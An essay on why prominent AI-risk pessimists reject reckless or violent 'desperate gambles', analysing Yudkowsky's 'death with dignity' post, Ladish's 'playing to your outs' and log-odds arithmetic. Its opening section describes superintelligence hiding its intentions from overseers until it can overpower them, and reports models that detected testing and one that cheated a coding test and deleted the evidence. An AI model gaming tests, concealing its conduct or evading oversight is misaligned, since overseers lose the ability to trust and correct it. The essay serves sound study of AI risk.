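# Why some AI-risk pessimists reject desperate gambles despite high estimates of doom

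## What is a desperate gamble, and why might a high estimate of doom seem to justify one?

Some people who study artificial intelligence think it will probably cause human extinction. A person's doom estimate, or p(doom), is the probability they assign to advanced AI killing everyone or causing a comparably permanent catastrophe. The pessimists are people whose estimate is high, often well above half. Such an estimate seems to justify almost anything, because if everyone is about to die, even a reckless or vicious act can seem worth trying for a small chance of preventing it. A desperate gamble is an act defended in this way. Yet several of the best-known pessimists refuse such gambles and urge others to refuse them too.

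### Why some people expect superintelligence to kill everyone

These pessimists fear superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. He told Yascha Mounk in an interview for the magazine Persuasion that if anyone builds such a system, everyone on the planet will most likely die.

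The argument starts from how engineers make AI systems. As MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), they don't write an AI's behavior line by line, but write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the result talks like a person. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do or why. Soares says in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) that AIs are "grown not crafted". So the makers have no reliable way to make an AI want to keep people alive. A superintelligence that didn't want this would have plain reasons to get rid of people, who might try to switch it off and who use land and energy it could put to other purposes.

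Engineers usually get past ignorance of this kind by trial and error, fixing a prototype after it fails. Yudkowsky thinks this may not work for superintelligence, because a failure might kill everyone before anyone could learn from it. Methods that control a weaker system may stop working on a much stronger one, and a system that understands its overseers could hide its intentions until it can overpower them. He points out that recent models usually notice when someone is testing them, and that some have cheated on a coding test and then removed the evidence.

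Some people outside MIRI accept a good part of this. Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, and he joined the company's board in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects humanity to lose control of a superintelligence permanently if it builds one without more robust alignment, and thinks most people could then die. Others regard the case as open, including Kraus (2025), who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book-length argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

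### Who the pessimists are

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He dropped this assumption within a few years, and MIRI turned to alignment. By 2023 its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they prioritized persuading governments to halt the race by international agreement. In a September 2025 profile, which DT Next republished as *DoomsdAI*, a New York Times reporter recalled Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him.

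*AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) reports that Soares told The Times the probability of extinction is "at least 95%" if current trends continue. He campaigns to change those trends, so his overall estimate, including the chance that they change, could be lower.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, reaches a similar total for different reasons. In 2024 he put the chance that all humans will be dead by 2050 at about 85%. He attributes roughly 35 percentage points to humanity losing control of one of the first AIs with general, human-level ability, and the other 50 to a slower process in which people keep control at first but hand over one industry after another to machines. Eventually the machines can sustain an economy without people, and pollution, exhausted resources or war kills the humans who remain.

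Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the probability of doom at 70% in 2025. Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. He contributed an argument to this dispute in his reply to Yudkowsky's April 2022 "death with dignity" post, which was about how to act when survival looks nearly hopeless.

Specialists disagree enormously about the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, while AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

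### The case for gambling

The reasoning fits in one line. If survival has a 1% chance, a scheme with a 3% chance triples it, however ugly the scheme.

The case for a gamble looks even stronger when counted in lives. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points for eight billion people saves 160 million lives on average, not counting future generations. The harm from a fraud, a burned building or a murder looks tiny by comparison, so someone who accepts this reasoning will have trouble naming a crime it would not justify.

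But the one-line version skips a step, and a little notation brings it out. Write *p* for the chance of survival without the scheme and *q* for the chance that the scheme works. If the scheme fails, the world keeps whatever chance remains after the failure; call that *r*. Then

survival with the scheme = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

and, if survival is all that counts, the scheme is worth trying whenever this total exceeds *p*.

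If someone switches on an unverified superintelligence that will either behave well or kill everyone, failure leaves no chance of survival. So *r* is zero, and the gamble improves the odds only if *q* is larger than *p*, as when *q* is 3% and *p* is 1%. The pessimists' own estimates give very different answers for the same 3% gamble. Yudkowsky's 99.5% chance of doom leaves a 0.5% chance of survival, which the gamble would multiply by six. Critch's 85% leaves 15%, which the gamble would cut to a fifth, and Mowshowitz's 70% leaves 30%, which it would cut to a tenth. A high doom estimate therefore favors this sort of gamble only when the remaining chance of survival is lower than the gamble's chance of success. Critch has written that he most wants to raise the remaining 15%, or at least keep it from shrinking.

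According to Yudkowsky, most people who argue that a high estimate of doom would justify violence are not pessimists. They oppose AI regulation or find the danger unbelievable, and they argue that because belief in extinction would justify violence, the belief must be false, or at least nobody should voice it. Yudkowsky calls this an appeal to consequences, since whether a machine can kill everyone does not depend on what people might do if they thought so. A related taunt is that pessimists who stay peaceful cannot mean what they say. Yudkowsky replies that many people in 1945 believed that if every country got nuclear weapons, someone would eventually use them. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, because the problem was each country's incentive to arm itself, and attacks would not have changed that. They worked toward a system of international controls.

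### The gambles in dispute

The acts that people argue about fall into three kinds, which differ in who takes the risk and who gets hurt.

The most ambitious desperate gamble is to build or deploy a superhuman AI that nobody has verified as safe. The purpose is often a pivotal act, meaning a single action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys the specialized chips on which all such AIs run. The builder does not know whether the AI will do only what it was built to do. The attempt is tempting when a rival who looks more careless is a few months behind, because holding back then seems only to change whose AI kills everyone. It puts everyone on Earth at risk without their consent.

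A milder version of this reasoning is common inside AI companies, where people defend their work by saying that someone less careful would otherwise build advanced AI first. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and accused such companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, publicly backed him. Axios reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The companies do not describe themselves as desperate, and most of their leaders give doom estimates far below Yudkowsky's, so the term "desperate gamble" fits their work only loosely.

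Another kind of desperate gamble uses deceit or lawbreaking to gain money or influence. A researcher might tell donors that a project is promising when he thinks it is worthless, to keep his team together in case a better idea turns up. A campaigner might exaggerate a test result to frighten legislators, or someone might steal and give the proceeds to safety research. These gambles are easier to excuse than the others because nobody dies, but they work only while people trust whoever takes them.

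The remaining kind of desperate gamble is sabotage or violence against AI companies. On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the suspect was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old, and that both protest groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. An AI safety advocate wrote in *You can't trust violence* that it was the first violent incident he knew of in the name of AI safety. Yudkowsky considers such acts different in kind from states' use of force under published law, which he thinks a treaty against superintelligence would need.

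### What the argument takes for granted

The one-line argument depends on four assumptions, all of which pessimists dispute: the doom estimate is right, the estimate of the scheme's odds is right, the scheme does no harm elsewhere, and only the outcome matters.

A small error in the doom estimate can reverse the result. If the chance of survival is 4% instead of 1%, gambling on the untested superintelligence, which has a 3% chance of behaving well, makes survival less likely. Few people would claim to know such a number to within three points. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, said anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess". Even Yudkowsky, whose estimate is near the top of the range, wants people to be able to use any source of hope he may have missed.

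The scheme's odds tend to get less scrutiny and usually come from whoever thought of it. Someone who has concluded that his family will die is badly placed to judge whether a plan has a 3% chance or none. Yudkowsky's central point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is that being desperate does not make an act work. In the notation above, being convinced of doom bears on *p* but is no evidence about *q*. A person could be certain of extinction and still have no reason to think that burning down a house would prevent it.

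The third premise concerns *r*, the chance of survival that remains if the gamble fails. "Triples it" makes sense only if a failed attempt leaves the other routes to survival about as likely as before, or if their chances were too small to matter. Suppose an act of sabotage has one chance in a thousand of saving the world, and that its failure turns the public and governments against AI safety, so that the chance of survival by other routes falls from 1% to 0.8%. The total chance of survival is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.008, or about 0.9%, so the sabotage has lowered it even though it was only 1% to begin with. These numbers are invented, but the advocate in *You can't trust violence* fears the same mechanism. He expects terrorism to help critics discredit the movement, give governments a pretext for crackdowns on dissent, and push AI into the realm of national security, where public oversight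 and international cooperation become much harder.

Mowshowitz challenges the assumption that only outcomes count. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), written after the attack on Altman, he called violence immoral and ineffective, and added that it "would be immoral even if it were effective". Philosophers call such a rule a side constraint. It limits what a person may do in pursuit of a goal, and the person does not weigh it against the goal. The calculation about 160 million lives is irrelevant to someone who accepts such a constraint, because the forbidden act was never an option.

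Someone who defends desperate gambles can answer objections to the numbers by imagining a better scheme, one with good odds whose failure nobody would ever trace to the movement. That reply doesn't work against Mowshowitz's refusal, which doesn't depend on any of the quantities in the formula. But Mowshowitz then has to answer a harder question about why a rule should hold even when breaking it really would save everyone.

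## What does Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post tell a pessimist to do?

Mowshowitz's question comes up only if some forbidden act would save everyone. Yudkowsky doubts that any would, and he gave many of his reasons in a LessWrong post on April 1, 2022. He announced in the headline that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and told readers that humanity was almost certain to lose. He wanted them to keep improving its chances anyway, without staking everything on some scheme because they thought they were dead without it.

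### A chance of survival that rounds to zero

Yudkowsky began by saying that MIRI had not solved alignment and that Christiano's proposals had no chance of working before someone built a fatal system. The best he expected from Chris Olah's research into what goes on inside neural networks was that someone at the AI company DeepMind might one day report, very tentatively, that a system seemed to be planning to deceive the people running it. The managers would ask what to do and nobody would know, because spotting a dangerous plan doesn't show anyone how to build a system without one. The managers would then carry on, since the warning was uncertain and their competitors were close behind.

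Yudkowsky also didn't expect much from restraint by the more careful companies. If DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he wrote, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He did not discuss governments forcing all the companies to stop, which MIRI's leaders had made their main aim by 2023. One commenter already thought in 2022 that he underestimated what federal policy could do. MIRI's change of course shows that the pessimists could come to work hardest on a route they had hardly counted on a year or so before, though it doesn't show that survival was ever likely.

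Yudkowsky wrote the chance of survival as 0%, and remarked that doubling it would only take it from 0% to 0%. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, told readers that the zero was not literal. He took it to mean a chance too low to estimate well, though he said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky thought it was as low as one in a billion. This matters for gambles because if the chance were exactly zero, any scheme with some hope of working would improve it. Yudkowsky's case against desperate schemes depends on the chance being small but real, so that a bad scheme could reduce it.

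### Changing the goal

Few people can work hard for years to raise a tiny chance of survival slightly. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that readers measure success by whether they helped humanity die with a little more dignity than it otherwise would. For example, it would be more dignified if a company's managers heard a serious warning and overrode it for reasonable-sounding reasons than if nobody had tried to produce one. He similarly defended MIRI's failed research, arguing that nobody could be sure the problem was too hard until someone had seriously tried to solve it.

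Yudkowsky measures dignity by the log-odds of humanity's survival, a logarithmic scale on which doubling a tiny chance always counts as the same gain, however tiny the chance was. Anything that makes survival more likely therefore adds dignity, and nothing else does. Someone who pursues dignity is still trying to save everyone, and Yudkowsky admits that with enough dignity humanity might survive. He only tells readers not to set their hearts on that. They can take pride in their own contribution instead, and he jokingly awards a hundred points to anyone who earns humanity one.

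According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a reader's short summary, people who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of working will often do nothing. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that something they do will probably work, which many pessimists call hope. Or they could change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposes, from surviving to making survival more likely. Changing the goal does less damage than self-persuasion because it leaves their beliefs about the world unchanged, while a false belief leads to errors in their other predictions and decisions. One commenter compared it to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to the last breath without convincing themselves that a miracle is coming.

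The new goal has a drawback too, because it may sometimes favor a different act from the old one. Whether it does so for long shots depends on the mathematics of log-odds. In everyday conduct the two goals mostly agree. Yudkowsky describes this conduct by answering an imaginary reader, who first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death. "Don't be ridiculous," he replies, because acceptance would not improve anyone's odds. When he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, he worked himself partway to burnout, since effort moves the probability most in that range. By 2022 he let himself work a little less hard, though he still thought that fighting longer added something. In later answers he tells the reader not to wail in the streets, not to lie to keep people calm, and not to give up ethical rules for a plan that will fail anyway.

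### Which parts were a joke

The imaginary reader finally asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky says of course it is, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters got that desperate. When the reader asks which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true.

Bensinger explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, that only the post's headline and last answer were jokes. The rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views, with no more exaggeration than usual for him. Bensinger added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the danger and did not expect its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook or his way of motivating himself. When Bensinger had surveyed people in the field a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who answered put the risk at between 66% and 98%, so some of them were far more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

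Other evidence supports this. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, wrote that he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly everything in the post on days other than April Fools' Day. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky had already described "trying to die with more dignity" as a way of preparing for an unknown miracle.

One reader complained that if Yudkowsky meant the post, calling it a joke was a lie, and an awkward one in a post that told people not to lie. Yudkowsky answered that lies are intended to deceive, and that someone who says he is a teapot isn't lying if everyone knows he isn't one. But several commenters were unsure what Yudkowsky believed, and Bensinger, who had objected to the headline before publication, later thought it had been a mistake.

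### "We're all dead anyway"

In the part of the post most relevant to desperate gambles, the imaginary reader proposes a clever scheme for saving the world, despite strong arguments that it can't work. The reader says that if those arguments are right, everyone is going to die whatever anyone does, so it makes sense to act as if they are wrong. In a more careful version, the reader argues that a scheme makes no difference in the worlds where it is hopeless, so only the worlds where it is feasible should count in deciding whether to try it.

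Yudkowsky's main reply is that this misdescribes the worlds in which humanity survives. He thinks people survive there because they faced how bad things were, improved their chances where they could, and then had some luck that nobody could have predicted but that they were in a position to use. He warns that such luck is rare, because a mistake about a rocket usually makes it blow up sooner rather than fly better. But some unexpected break is still far more likely than the specific one that a given scheme needs.

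Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hundred lucky breaks could still save humanity, and that each has one chance in a thousand of happening. Someone who stakes everything on one of them, and would be sure to make full use of it, has a 0.1% chance of success. A team that has kept up its skills and watched the evidence might be able to use any of the hundred, but only one time in five. Its chance is close to 2%, about twenty times as high. The gamble would be the better choice if only a handful of breaks were possible, or if general readiness hardly ever proved useful. Yudkowsky has no data on either point and relies on his sense of how very difficult projects go.

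Yudkowsky had a fairly concrete idea of readiness. In the 2021 discussion he said he wanted a group of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing them. No such group existed, and he thought any world that got a lucky break would plausibly need one to take advantage of it. Bensinger's list included thinking ahead about which discoveries should make people more hopeful, and recruiting physicists who might see the problem differently. These preparations would be useful under many possible kinds of luck.

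People who make one comfortable assumption tend to make more. Suppose a researcher has a method for training a safe AI, but a test suggests that it fails on large systems, so he assumes that the crucial system will be small. When a rival company pulls ahead, he assumes that it will wait for him. Later he assumes that his managers will stop if something goes wrong, that the AI won't recognize his tests, and that nobody will steal it. His plan now needs all five assumptions to be true. If each independently has a one in five chance, the chance that all of them are true is about one in 3,000, although he never accepted a single assumption with odds worse than one in five. Yudkowsky says that if the argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption were sound, a person could use it exactly once, but people who reason this way usually don't keep track of how many times they have used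 it.

Multiplying the probabilities gives too low a figure if the assumptions tend to be true together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole situation is much more benign than pessimists think, and that each of the five assumptions would then have a 90% chance of holding. If each has a one in five chance overall, the chance that all five hold is about 3%, more than ninety times the multiplied figure. But someone who reasons this way has really made one large assumption, that the situation is benign, and can keep track of it. That assumption also does little to justify a desperate gamble, because more ordinary efforts would have a good chance too if things were that benign.

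Yudkowsky also argues that the scheme is less likely to work than it looks. He would give a plan for surviving superintelligence perhaps a 50% chance in practice even if it looked certain to succeed to him. If a plan in a complicated and untested domain looks 40% likely to work, he says, its real chance is 0%. He compares alignment to building rocket prototypes and to computer security, where things that ought to work keep failing for reasons nobody thought of. The forces involved are extreme, and nobody can test the system fully before facing them. Someone who estimates 40% has allowed for the problems he can think of, and most of the ones he has missed will lower the plan's chances.

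These figures are rules of thumb. Yudkowsky doesn't cite a record of how past schemes turned out, and it would be strange if every plan that looked 40% likely to work had no chance at all. The rule also applies only to first impressions. Someone who has heard the warning, looked for hidden problems and lowered their estimate from 40% to 1% has already made the correction, and the rule gives them no reason to lower it again.

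Finally, Yudkowsky thinks desperate schemes usually do harm. Someone who invents an unworkable plan and dismisses criticism by saying that everyone will die otherwise is unlikely to notice the damage it would do. Even a plan that fails harmlessly uses up money and people that could have gone to the patient work that helps in worlds where humanity survives.

### Room for a long shot

None of this refutes the arithmetic behind the case for gambling. Yudkowsky himself describes it as an argument about expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability, after some common-sense corrections. Someone who says that we're all dead anyway has set *p*, the chance of survival without the scheme, to zero. Yudkowsky replies that *p* is a little above zero, that *q*, the scheme's chance of working, is far smaller than its inventor believes, and that *r*, the chance of survival after the scheme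 fails, is likely to be lower than *p*. Most desperate schemes then lower the overall chance of survival, which is still the standard he judges them by.

Yudkowsky also objects to pretending more generally, because someone who has talked himself into believing in a scheme is less likely to notice its flaws or a better opportunity. This seems right to me, but a person can work on a long shot without believing it will succeed. A scientist can think a project has a 2% chance of success and still give it her full attention every day.

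Yudkowsky approves of some long shots. He wrote that humanity would die with more dignity if the companies at least tried an alignment scheme that the last sane observers gave a 0.1% chance of working. In that case, the estimate comes from skeptics, and the companies would otherwise go ahead with no scheme at all.

He drew a similar line in the comments. A reader asked about "Hail Mary" strategies, named after the desperate long pass in American football, which people had earlier rejected as too risky. Yudkowsky said he was much more cheerful about the ones that "don't explode when the passes fail" and so wouldn't destroy whatever hope was left. The reader suggested a propaganda campaign to halt the supply of computer chips and make outcasts of people who advance AI, though he conceded that the odds were low. Yudkowsky objected that this meant doing something bad when everyone would almost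 certainly die anyway, even if it bought a few years. But he favored starting at once on making people more intelligent, so that they might solve alignment, although he didn't think there would be time.

So his argument doesn't rule out a single, well-checked long shot. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and skeptical reviewers give a project a 0.1% chance of saving the world. The project takes a little effort away from everything else, which lowers the chance of surviving by other means from 1% to 0.99%. The total chance of survival is about 1.09%, so the project is worth doing.

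Switching on an unverified superintelligence, where failure leaves no chance, is much harder to justify. The reviewers would have to give it more than a 1% chance of behaving well, after every correction for optimism. By Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, even a system that looked 40% likely to behave well would almost certainly behave badly. This part of his refusal depends on a factual judgment about AI, so someone who accepts his method but thinks alignment is a more forgiving problem could reach the opposite answer.

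### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepted the strategy but disliked the name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and the image of someone who has stopped fighting depressed him. He proposed "playing to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering that his friend Eli Rose had mentioned. An "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind usually loses by playing safe, so they work out which draws could save them and play as if one of those cards were coming.

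This is very close to the reasoning that Yudkowsky attacks. It works in Magic because the player knows what is in his deck, and because a narrow defeat is no better than a crushing one. Ladish warned readers not to assume that some unlikely scheme would succeed. They had to find a real out before they could play to it, and for the time being that might take most of their effort. They could look for new alignment strategies, exceptional researchers, or policies that would slow the race.

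Yudkowsky also distinguished comfortable assumptions from conditions that any successful plan requires. For instance, someone might develop better tests for dangerous AI systems while doubting that companies will act on the results. She is working on one necessary part of a solution and leaving the rest to others, without assuming they will do it. The low odds of overall success don't make her work a mistake.

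In the discussion under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Joe Collman objected that nobody outside a card game knows all their outs, so a person who plays to the ones he can think of may ruin others he never noticed. For example, extreme plans to buy time can look rational to anyone who assumes that nobody will find another way. People rarely state that assumption or ask whether it is true. Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and said he didn't currently know of any, but he thought that raising humanity's dignity was no easier. He expects that in most worlds where people win, some of them will have found an out and played to it.

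Another commenter pointed out that the phrase makes winning the only thing that counts. A drastic act might be worth a great deal of suffering if it improved the chance of survival by two percentage points, but might not be if it improved it by only 0.02 points. A player with only one out is supposed to take it either way. Ladish had written that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. That is probably true, but it leaves open what to do if every remaining plan is unlikely to work and the best one is crazy.

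Collman still worried that a phrase that inspires most readers can do harm if it sets off a few, because it is much easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish called the concern legitimate but noted that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example is not very reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

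One of the defenders of "dignity" in the same discussion argued that it is a more sensitive measure than the chance of success. When two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%, a person may still see that one is saner and more careful. He compared this to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are. The measure is only as good as the person's idea of dignity, though, and he warned that dignity must not come to mean avoiding a fuss or not looking strange.

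### Whether the post discouraged people

Ladish thought the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than the dangerous plans of a few. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who was less motivated because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. A commenter on the original post wrote that, whatever the odds, aiming to die with dignity felt like giving up.

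Others reacted in the opposite way. One reader said the post had helped convince him to try to solve alignment, because he could no longer leave it to the experts. A year later another commenter guessed that most people who had recently entered the field had done so mainly because of the post. Other forum members doubted that the share was that high, although one said newcomers mentioned this post to him more often than any other. These anecdotes come from people engaged enough to join the discussion, so they can't show how many readers quietly gave up.

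A discouraged computer science student at MIT made the mistake that Yudkowsky's post warns against. He wrote that the post had persuaded him and a friend not to work on alignment. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky was right, trying was hopeless, so their only hope was that Yudkowsky was wrong and the problem was easy or not real. Another commenter replied that assuming away the whole problem was an extreme case of what the post criticized. Bensinger agreed, and added that a low chance of success is not the same as a negligible one. He advised the student to work out his own view of the danger before deciding.

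One participant in the discussion of Ladish's proposal thought people might need both phrases at different times. He thought facing the grim odds, as Yudkowsky asks, makes people less tempted to deceive themselves or break ethical rules. He had gone through something like a period of mourning himself and considered it important. But he didn't think mourning was the right mood for daily work, and he expected many people to work better by thinking about their outs.

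## Does maximizing the log-odds of survival rule out long shots?

There are two ways to apply the log-odds measure to a gamble, and under the one Yudkowsky appears to intend, a pessimist should accept many long shots. The measure seems at first to favor patience over gambling because it gives substantial weight to small improvements in a tiny chance of survival.

### What one bit is worth

If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds of survival are *p* / (1 − *p*), and

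log-odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Log-odds are measured here in bits, and gaining one bit means doubling the odds. Raising the probability of survival from 50% to 66.7% changes the odds from even to 2 to 1 and the log-odds from 0 to 1. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% changes the log-odds from −9.96 to −8.96, which is also a gain of about one bit, although the first step adds 167 times as many percentage points.

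| Chance of survival | Chance after gaining one bit | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A graph of probability against log-odds is an S-shaped curve, which Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. It is nearly flat at the bottom and top and steep in the middle.

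On the log-odds scale, a year's work that raises the probability of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as one that raises it from 50% to about 67%. Someone who looks only at the probability may round both 0.1% and 0.2% to zero. The gains also add up, since ten doublings of the odds would raise the probability from 0.1% to just over 50%. The scale thus keeps effort meaningful even when survival is very unlikely. The expected number of lives saved is also a good reason to work, and the scale mainly makes that reason easier to feel.

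### A scale for people who disagree about doom

Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the idea of valuing actions in log-odds. He thought people with very different views of alignment could agree more easily on how many bits a project was worth than on how much it reduced the risk.

Christiano imagined a breakthrough that impressed both him and Yudkowsky. He might lower his estimate of doom from 20% to 10%, while Yudkowsky might go from 99% to 98%. The gains in log-odds of survival are similar, about 1.2 and 1.0 bits, even though Christiano has halved his estimate and Yudkowsky has reduced his by about a hundredth. Christiano concluded that they mostly agree on how much the work helps and disagree on how doomed humanity was to begin with.

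Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Finding the first digit gains 3.32 bits, whether two or nine dials remain.

A third commenter suggested why alignment research might work like this. Suppose the research has to reach some unknown level of quality, *t*, before humanity is safe. Its expected quality is *m*, and the actual quality varies around *m* according to a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with spread *s*. The probability of success is then

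*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*m* − *t*)/*s*))

and its log-odds, in natural logarithms, are simply (*m* − *t*)/*s*. Raising the expected quality by one unit always adds 1/*s*, however far away the threshold is.

That result depends on the shape of the distribution. With a normal distribution, an improvement of one standard deviation is worth about 4.1 bits to someone who starts three standard deviations short of the threshold, but only 2.4 bits to someone who starts one short. So two people who agree about the research could still disagree about how many bits it is worth.

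### One gamble, two answers

Log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so if each option has one overall probability of survival, ranking the options by log-odds gives the same order as ranking them by probability. The rankings can differ when an option might lead to several different probabilities, because a person can combine those probabilities before or after converting them to log-odds.

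An invented example shows the difference. The chance of survival is 1%, and a gamble has a 10% chance of raising it to 20% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.1%. The overall probability with the gamble is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 2.09%

The log-odds of 2.09% are −5.55 bits, up from −6.63 at 1%, so someone who combines the probabilities first accepts the gamble. Someone who instead takes the log-odds of each result and averages them gets

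0.1 × (−2.00) + 0.9 × (−9.96) = −9.17

which is much lower than −6.63, and refuses.

The answers differ because a small drop in probability near zero is a large drop in log-odds. Falling from 1% to 0.1% loses less than one percentage point, while rising from 1% to 20% gains 19. In log-odds, the fall loses 3.3 bits and the rise gains only 4.6, which is far too little to make up for a loss that is nine times as likely.

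Maximizing average log-odds therefore makes people risk-averse when survival is unlikely but reckless when it is likely. Suppose that humanity has a 99% chance of survival, and that a gamble has a 90% chance of raising it to 99.9% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 80%. The gamble more than doubles the risk of extinction, from 1% to 2.09%. But it raises the average base-2 log-odds of survival from 6.63 to 9.17, so someone maximizing that average would take it.

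One commenter on Yudkowsky's post called the measure incoherent for a related reason. A fifty-fifty lottery between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives an overall chance of 0.55%, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But the lottery's average log-odds are −8.30, which is worse than −7.64 for the flat 0.5%. So the ranking depends on whether the lottery is still undecided when someone does the calculation. That conflicts with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice, in which only the final probability of each outcome matters, not how many stages of chance lead to it.

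The commenter pointed out that averaging log-odds could also give people a reason to avoid information. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a test will show with equal probability that it is either 0.1% or 1.9%. The test would lower the average log-odds from −6.63 to −7.83, so someone maximizing that average would decline to take it. Yudkowsky is unlikely to want this, since he tells readers to go on facing the truth until the end.

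Maximizing the average log-odds of survival does rule out switching on an unverified superintelligence that will kill everyone if it fails. Failure leaves a survival chance of zero, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so the average is minus infinity. But this reasoning rules out too much. Someone facing a 99% risk of extinction would have to refuse a system with a 99% chance of making survival very likely and a 1% chance of killing everyone. And since humanity will eventually either survive or not, every plan ends in log-odds of plus or minus infinity. Anyone who averages log-odds therefore has to do so at some earlier point, and the answer depends on which point they choose.

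### Betting a bankroll

Yudkowsky replied that scoring by log-odds makes sense for the same reason that gamblers bet only part of their money. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial, illustrates this with a coin game in which a player starts with $100 and can bet on 300 tosses. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, and each bet wins or loses the amount staked. Betting $1 on heads each time earns $60 on average. Staking everything every time gives the highest average winnings, but the player has only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten tosses. Bernoulli proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, and John Larry Kelly Jr. reached the same answer in 1956. In this game, that means staking 20% of the money each time, which leaves a typical player with about $42,000.

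Yudkowsky's example was a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the player's money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. The bet slightly raises the player's average wealth, but turning it down is sensible if more chances to bet are coming. He thought collecting bits of log-odds was similarly sensible for someone who is near the bottom of the curve, expects more opportunities to gain bits, does not expect a chance to win a large lump of probability all at once, and has some prospect of reaching the region where further gains shrink. "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," he wrote, and he meant dignity as a short-term goal until humanity had climbed out of the flat part of the curve.

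So he treats log-odds as a shortcut for taking later opportunities into account. The 1% gamble shows when the shortcut works. Suppose later work will add a fixed number of bits whether or not the gamble succeeds.

| Bits that later work adds | Final chance of survival without the gamble | Final chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 11.7% |

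The gamble is worth taking if little work remains. But if later work will add five more bits of log-odds, the gamble halves the chance of survival, because failure leaves the odds too low for that work to rescue humanity. Success doesn't compensate for this, because later work adds less to the chance of survival when that chance is already high.

This is awkward for Yudkowsky, because his forecast in the post was close to the top of the table. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few more bits, then bad news that made the situation look even worse, and then extinction. If humanity never leaves the flat part of the curve, its chance of survival stays roughly proportional to its odds, and the gamble that raises the average odds is the better choice. So the bankroll analogy gives a moderate pessimist more reason for caution than someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

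The commenter who raised the lottery problem also objected that anyone who expects to gain bits later should raise their estimate now. If three more bits are coming, the chance of survival is already 7.5%, not 1%. The choice is then between 7.5% without the gamble and 7.4% with it, which can be compared without logarithms. That seems correct, but few people can forecast later work well enough to make the comparison, and a rule of thumb that protects future opportunities may still serve them better than a bad forecast.

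### Where effort counts most

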